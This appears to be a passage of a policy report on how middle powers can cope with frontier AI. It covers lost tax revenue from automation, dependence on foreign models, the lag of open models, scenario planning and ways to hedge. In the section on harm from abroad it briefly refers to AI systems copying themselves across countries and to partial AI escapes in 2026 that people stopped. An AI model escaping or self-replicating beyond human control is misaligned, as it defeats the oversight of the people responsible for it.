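In a hypothetical example, a firm pays €50m a year in wages, and the state takes 40 per cent of that in income tax and social contributions. AI replaces half the staff, while the firm's output and prices stay the same. The state loses €10m in wage taxes and spends €7m on support for the unemployed. The firm saves €25m in wages, pays some of it to an AI supplier, and pays 25 per cent tax on the rest.

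| Price of the AI | Extra local profit | Extra profit tax | Net change in the state's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2m | €23m | €5.75m | −€11.25m |
| €10m | €15m | €3.75m | −€13.25m |
| €20m | €5m | €1.25m | −€15.75m |

The state loses money even when the AI is almost free, because it taxes wages more heavily than profits. That part of the problem is domestic, and a government could fix some of it by changing its tax system. If the AI costs €2m, the government would need to tax the local profit at 74 per cent to cover the €17m of lost tax and extra support. If it costs €10m, even a 100 per cent tax would not be enough. The example leaves out workers who find new jobs and customers who benefit from lower prices, so it probably overstates the long-run loss.

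Forethought is more optimistic about where the profits will go. AI needs other inputs to produce anything of value, and most of those inputs are outside the United States, so most of the added value should be too. This depends on other countries being able to buy frontier AI. Leicht warns in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that the gains may also be temporary. Weavers briefly prospered from cheap machine-made yarn, until power looms replaced them.

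A government could tax the imported AI itself, but a small country would struggle to keep such a tax under American pressure. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

### Harm that starts elsewhere

Domestic law can do much less against a war, a pandemic, or an AI system that copies itself to computers in many countries than against an ordinary cyberattack. A government could remove such an AI system from its own networks, but copies in other countries could spread back into them.

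Countries can partly make up for this by working together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. If several of them shared warnings, one country's discovery of an intrusion could protect the others within hours.

Joint defence would probably not contain an escaped superintelligence any better than patching would, but preparation can still limit the damage from weaker systems and from failures that people manage to stop. The case for preparation therefore depends on such partial failures being reasonably likely, which seems a fair assumption since all the escapes of 2026 were of this kind. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, a Canadian report based on an exercise co-hosted with the government's Privy Council Office, urges governments to start work immediately on the most challenging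 scenarios as well.

### When a law slows adoption or gives false assurance

A badly designed law can leave a country less prepared. If a hospital needs six months' approval for every new version of a diagnostic model, its patients will get outdated versions. RUSI's commentary argues that people will accept AI only if those deploying it put safety first, so some rules may speed up adoption. A law could secure much of both public trust and access to up-to-date models by requiring a single approval of the hospital's testing procedure, which the hospital would then apply to each new version.

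False assurance is harder to notice. When South Korea's AI law took effect, a minister could truthfully have said that the country regulated frontier AI, even though the government believed that no existing model was subject to the law's extra duties. Brookings calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". That criticism is too harsh on reporting and security duties, which are useful even to a dependent country, but it is a fair warning against measuring readiness by counting laws.

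### Carnegie's four worlds

Winter-Levy and his colleagues think the right strategy for a middle power depends on the speed of frontier progress and on the "frontier premium", the advantage of the best systems over open or cheap alternatives. Each can be high or low, which gives four possible worlds.

"Chokepoint World" is a scenario of fast progress with a large premium, in which one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. The companies learn to block distillation and protect their research from competitors, while American export controls preserve the US lead in chips. Washington then has the means and the motive to restrict access to the best models. Allies may lobby for privileged access for their government agencies, but the public in those countries gets little or none.

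The other three worlds are "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage". Their names most naturally fit the remaining combinations as follows.

| World | Progress | Premium | Who is likely to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | The United States, its developers and perhaps suppliers it cannot replace |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Countries that can reorganise quickly, but also attackers |
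| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | The United States and the allies it trusts |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Firms and public services that use AI well |

According to Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize*, smaller states can quickly adopt frontier capabilities through open models and online services if progress is fast and copying is easy. How well their institutions can use those capabilities then matters most. A small country whose ministries can change their procedures in weeks might do better than a large one that takes years to buy software. But criminals would get the same models, so security at home would matter more than access.

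If progress is slower but bottlenecks persist, Georgetown Law expects smaller states to become dependent on whoever controls the chips and data centres, though they would at least have time to negotiate. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) compares favoured partners to NATO allies that receive nuclear technology under tight safeguards. To qualify, a country would have to be useful to its patron and show that it could prevent leaks.

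Most governments would have the easiest time if progress were slow and the premium small, because open models would limit what developers could charge and ordinary legislation would have time to take effect.

A country could lose its supply of new open models just after a disaster had shown how much it needed them. AI Frontiers suggests that if people misused open models badly enough, even China might stop publishing its strongest ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* describes a survey in which more than 60 per cent of respondents said that a serious accident, or the nationalisation of a frontier laboratory, would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands.

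Winter-Levy and his colleagues think holding a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI most threatens middle powers. This does little to help a country without one. They also recommend gathering information, keeping options open and hedging against the most dangerous outcomes, which any government can do.

### Where the two variables stand

80,000 Hours estimates China's lag at six and a half months. Most of China's best models are open, so open models trail closed ones by roughly the same amount. AISI's estimate for cyber tasks is similar, now four to seven months, and has been shrinking. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, compares this pattern to a rubber band and calls it the great equaliser, at least for now.

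Chinese companies may not keep publishing their best models. 80,000 Hours reports that six of them together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and giving models away makes it harder to earn more. Leicht adds that a free download is not enough, because running a modern open model takes a lot of computing power.

AISI's estimate of the doubling time for AI cyber capabilities has fallen from eight months to four. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, puts the doubling time at five months for cybersecurity and seven for software development.

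If capability doubles every *d* months and open models are *g* months behind, the best model is ahead by a factor of 2^(g/d). The table uses AISI's two doubling times, the current lag of six and a half months, and a lag of 12 months, which Leicht considers realistic if the best models become less available.

| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Open models 6.5 months behind | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
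| Open models 12 months behind | 2.8 times | 8 times |

The factor refers to the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, so it does not mean a port or a clinic would work eight times better. But it shows that measuring a lag in months can be misleading, because a lag of six and a half months when progress is fast leaves open models further behind than a 12-month lag when progress is slow. For cybersecurity, the world at the end of 2026 looks closest to "Transform or Die".

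Forecasts of AGI vary much more than Negele and colleagues' range of 2030 to 2040 suggests. The combined forecast of 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in late 2023 put the chance that machines would outperform people at every task at 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. The survey used a more demanding definition of AGI and came before most of the recent progress, so the 2047 date deserves less weight now.

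### A law that takes three years to bind

A law proposed in January 2027 that became binding in January 2030 would be fairly quick. For the EU AI Act, more than five years passed between the Commission's proposal and the start of its enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

In three years, AISI's measure of cyber capability would grow about 23-fold at the older rate and 512-fold at the newer one. Neither rate is certain to continue, but a law that lists specific capabilities would probably be out of date at either rate. If open models continued to lag behind closed ones by as much as they do now, they would match everything closed models could do on the day of the proposal by the middle of 2027. Anyone could then use those capabilities for about two and a half years before the law applied.

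Such a law could still be worth passing. If there is, say, a 20 per cent chance that AGI arrives before 2030, the law will take effect in time in four cases out of five. But a very early arrival would also leave everyone else less time to prepare, so the cases in which the law comes too late may include the worst outcomes.

Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI. A government can reduce the delay by hiring and patching before the statute passes. Parliament can also authorise stronger duties in advance, to take effect when models pass a stated test. Fist and colleagues propose that the United States similarly set thresholds now for when automated AI research becomes dangerous, and slow the riskiest work only if AI crosses one. Choosing the test would be difficult, but officials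 could argue about it before an emergency.

### One country in two worlds

A hypothetical country of 15 million people exports food through one large port, buys all its AI from abroad and makes nothing the AI industry needs. In 2027 it has to choose its policies without knowing what kind of world it will face.

In the easier world, capability doubles every eight months and open models stay six and a half months behind. The port runs on an open model and can change suppliers within weeks, which it does when its current one raises prices. Clerical jobs disappear gradually, and much of the money firms save stays in the country. The three-year law takes effect before the most serious risks do.

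In the harder scenario, capability doubles every four months. In 2028 the US government restricts the best models to Americans and a few trusted allies, China stops publishing its own, and open models fall a year behind. The port can still schedule ships with an old model if its staff have practised switching to it. The country's software and call-centre companies lose customers to American competitors, which cuts tax revenue and raises spending on the unemployed. Its cyber defenders may face a hostile state with models eight times as capable as theirs, and the law has not yet taken effect.

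| Measure begun in 2027 | Slow progress, cheap open models | Fast progress, restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Patched systems and offline backups | Useful | Essential, but no longer sufficient |
| Contracts that allow switching, and local computers for open models | Lower prices | Essential services keep running |
| Income support that can expand quickly | Seldom needed in full | Needed early and hard to fund |
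| Subsidies for using AI | Good return | Good return only if firms can switch models |
| Shares in foreign AI companies | May lose money | Replace some of the lost tax |
| Approval of each model version | Tolerable delay | Hospitals fall further behind |
| Safety conditions on foreign developers | Developers might comply | Little effect on models they do not sell there |

The first three measures keep their value in both worlds. They also pass one of Fist and colleagues' tests for policies: a measure should have few drawbacks, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risk never comes. Governments are probably most likely to neglect the ability to switch models, because a second supplier looks wasteful while the first is still available. Brookings also recommends this ability, along with stocks of advanced chips and open models as a fallback.

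### Ways to reduce the dependence

Leicht told 80,000 Hours that countries should host data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access to the same models, on the same terms, as American businesses. A country that could build a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would have an attractive offer. He prefers deals with companies to deals with the US government, because a company with data centres abroad has a reason to lobby against restrictions. He said Britain's technology agreement with the United States had gone badly. The Americans had brought food safety standards into the talks, and OpenAI had gone back on its part of the data-centre plan.

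Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht, doubted that companies could do much if the US government wanted to stop them. Leicht replied that the June shutdown of Fable 5 had not broken the principle of equal access, since Americans had lost the model too. But the order restricted only foreigners, and next time Anthropic may be able to tell them apart from Americans. Anthropic had already limited its release of Mythos 5.1 to organisations in the United States. Leicht concedes that equal access to models with serious security implications would require shared security standards as well as data centres.

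The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the whole approach because she thinks integration with American laboratories will only deepen their hold on Europe, which would be giving them permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in return (Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*). Tax breaks would be an especially bad concession for a government that expects AI to reduce its revenue. A country that charges full price for its electricity and land avoids some of this criticism.

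**Hedging between suppliers.** Kazakhstan joined America's Pax Silica and, three weeks later, became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. The US State Department has since said that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively participating in initiatives with "a competing vision for super intelligence", according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. Choosing one side is also risky. Chatham House finds that junior partners have little room for manoeuvre when a superpower's priorities change. A mid-sized country may do best to hedge quietly, buying from several suppliers and staying out of both blocs' more political projects.

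Open models are the cheapest fallback, but a downloaded copy goes out of date. Governments could pay for a developer that stays four months behind the frontier and publishes everything. Leicht sees two ways to do this, both unattractive. An independent developer would cost almost as much as one at the frontier, while one that learned from American models would need access to them. The US government would also object that every dangerous capability would become public within four months.

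Faster adoption makes a country more productive, but it protects less against being cut off than Forethought hopes, because the country depends on the AI developer far more than the developer depends on it. A mid-sized economy might supply 1 per cent of a developer's revenue while relying on that developer's model to run its only large port. Adoption improves the country's bargaining position only if its essential services can run without that model.

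Public stakes in AI companies address the tax problem more directly. One per cent of a company worth $1 trillion costs $10bn. If the company's value grew fivefold, the stake would gain $40bn, most likely while the company was taking over work that the country used to tax. The stake is therefore a kind of insurance, and it may never pay out. It gives the country no right to use the models, and the US government could freeze the shares in a serious dispute, as Western governments froze Russia's reserves in 2022.

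### Is dependence survivable?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* is hopeful about middle powers. It argues that they have functioning economies and bureaucracies, and that they can concentrate on adapting to AI because they were never going to win the race to build it. The oiip paper also argues that dependence is manageable. Countries other than the United States and China can, in its view, get sufficient AI without building frontier models, so their real choice is between different forms of controlled dependence.

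According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, jurisdictions that trail the leaders might never catch up if advanced AI can improve itself rapidly and development still requires enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital. ECFR considers guaranteed access necessary to benefit from AI at all.

Leicht's position is in between. He thinks a country can be certain of not losing out to AGI only if it has its own, which would mean a joint project on the scale described earlier. He sees any other approach as a bet, for instance that open models will keep up or that profits will go to the businesses that use AI. But he thinks a country that makes enough of these bets will probably be fine.

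The disagreement is mostly about whether a lead in AI grows by itself. If a company can use a 12-month lead to build a 15-month one, a country that relies on older models falls further behind each year. If the lead does not grow, the country stays about half a year behind indefinitely. Measurements so far support the second possibility, since the gap in cyber tasks has narrowed. But they come from a period when developers sold most of their best models publicly and competitors could learn from them. The gap may widen if developers keep more models off general sale, as happened with Mythos 5.1.

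Even if the gap stays small, a country could grow richer by using imported AI and still lose some of its independence. Britain's AI talks with the United States turned to food standards when the best models were still freely on sale for most purposes. A government whose hospitals and ports could not run without those models would find it harder to refuse concessions in such talks.
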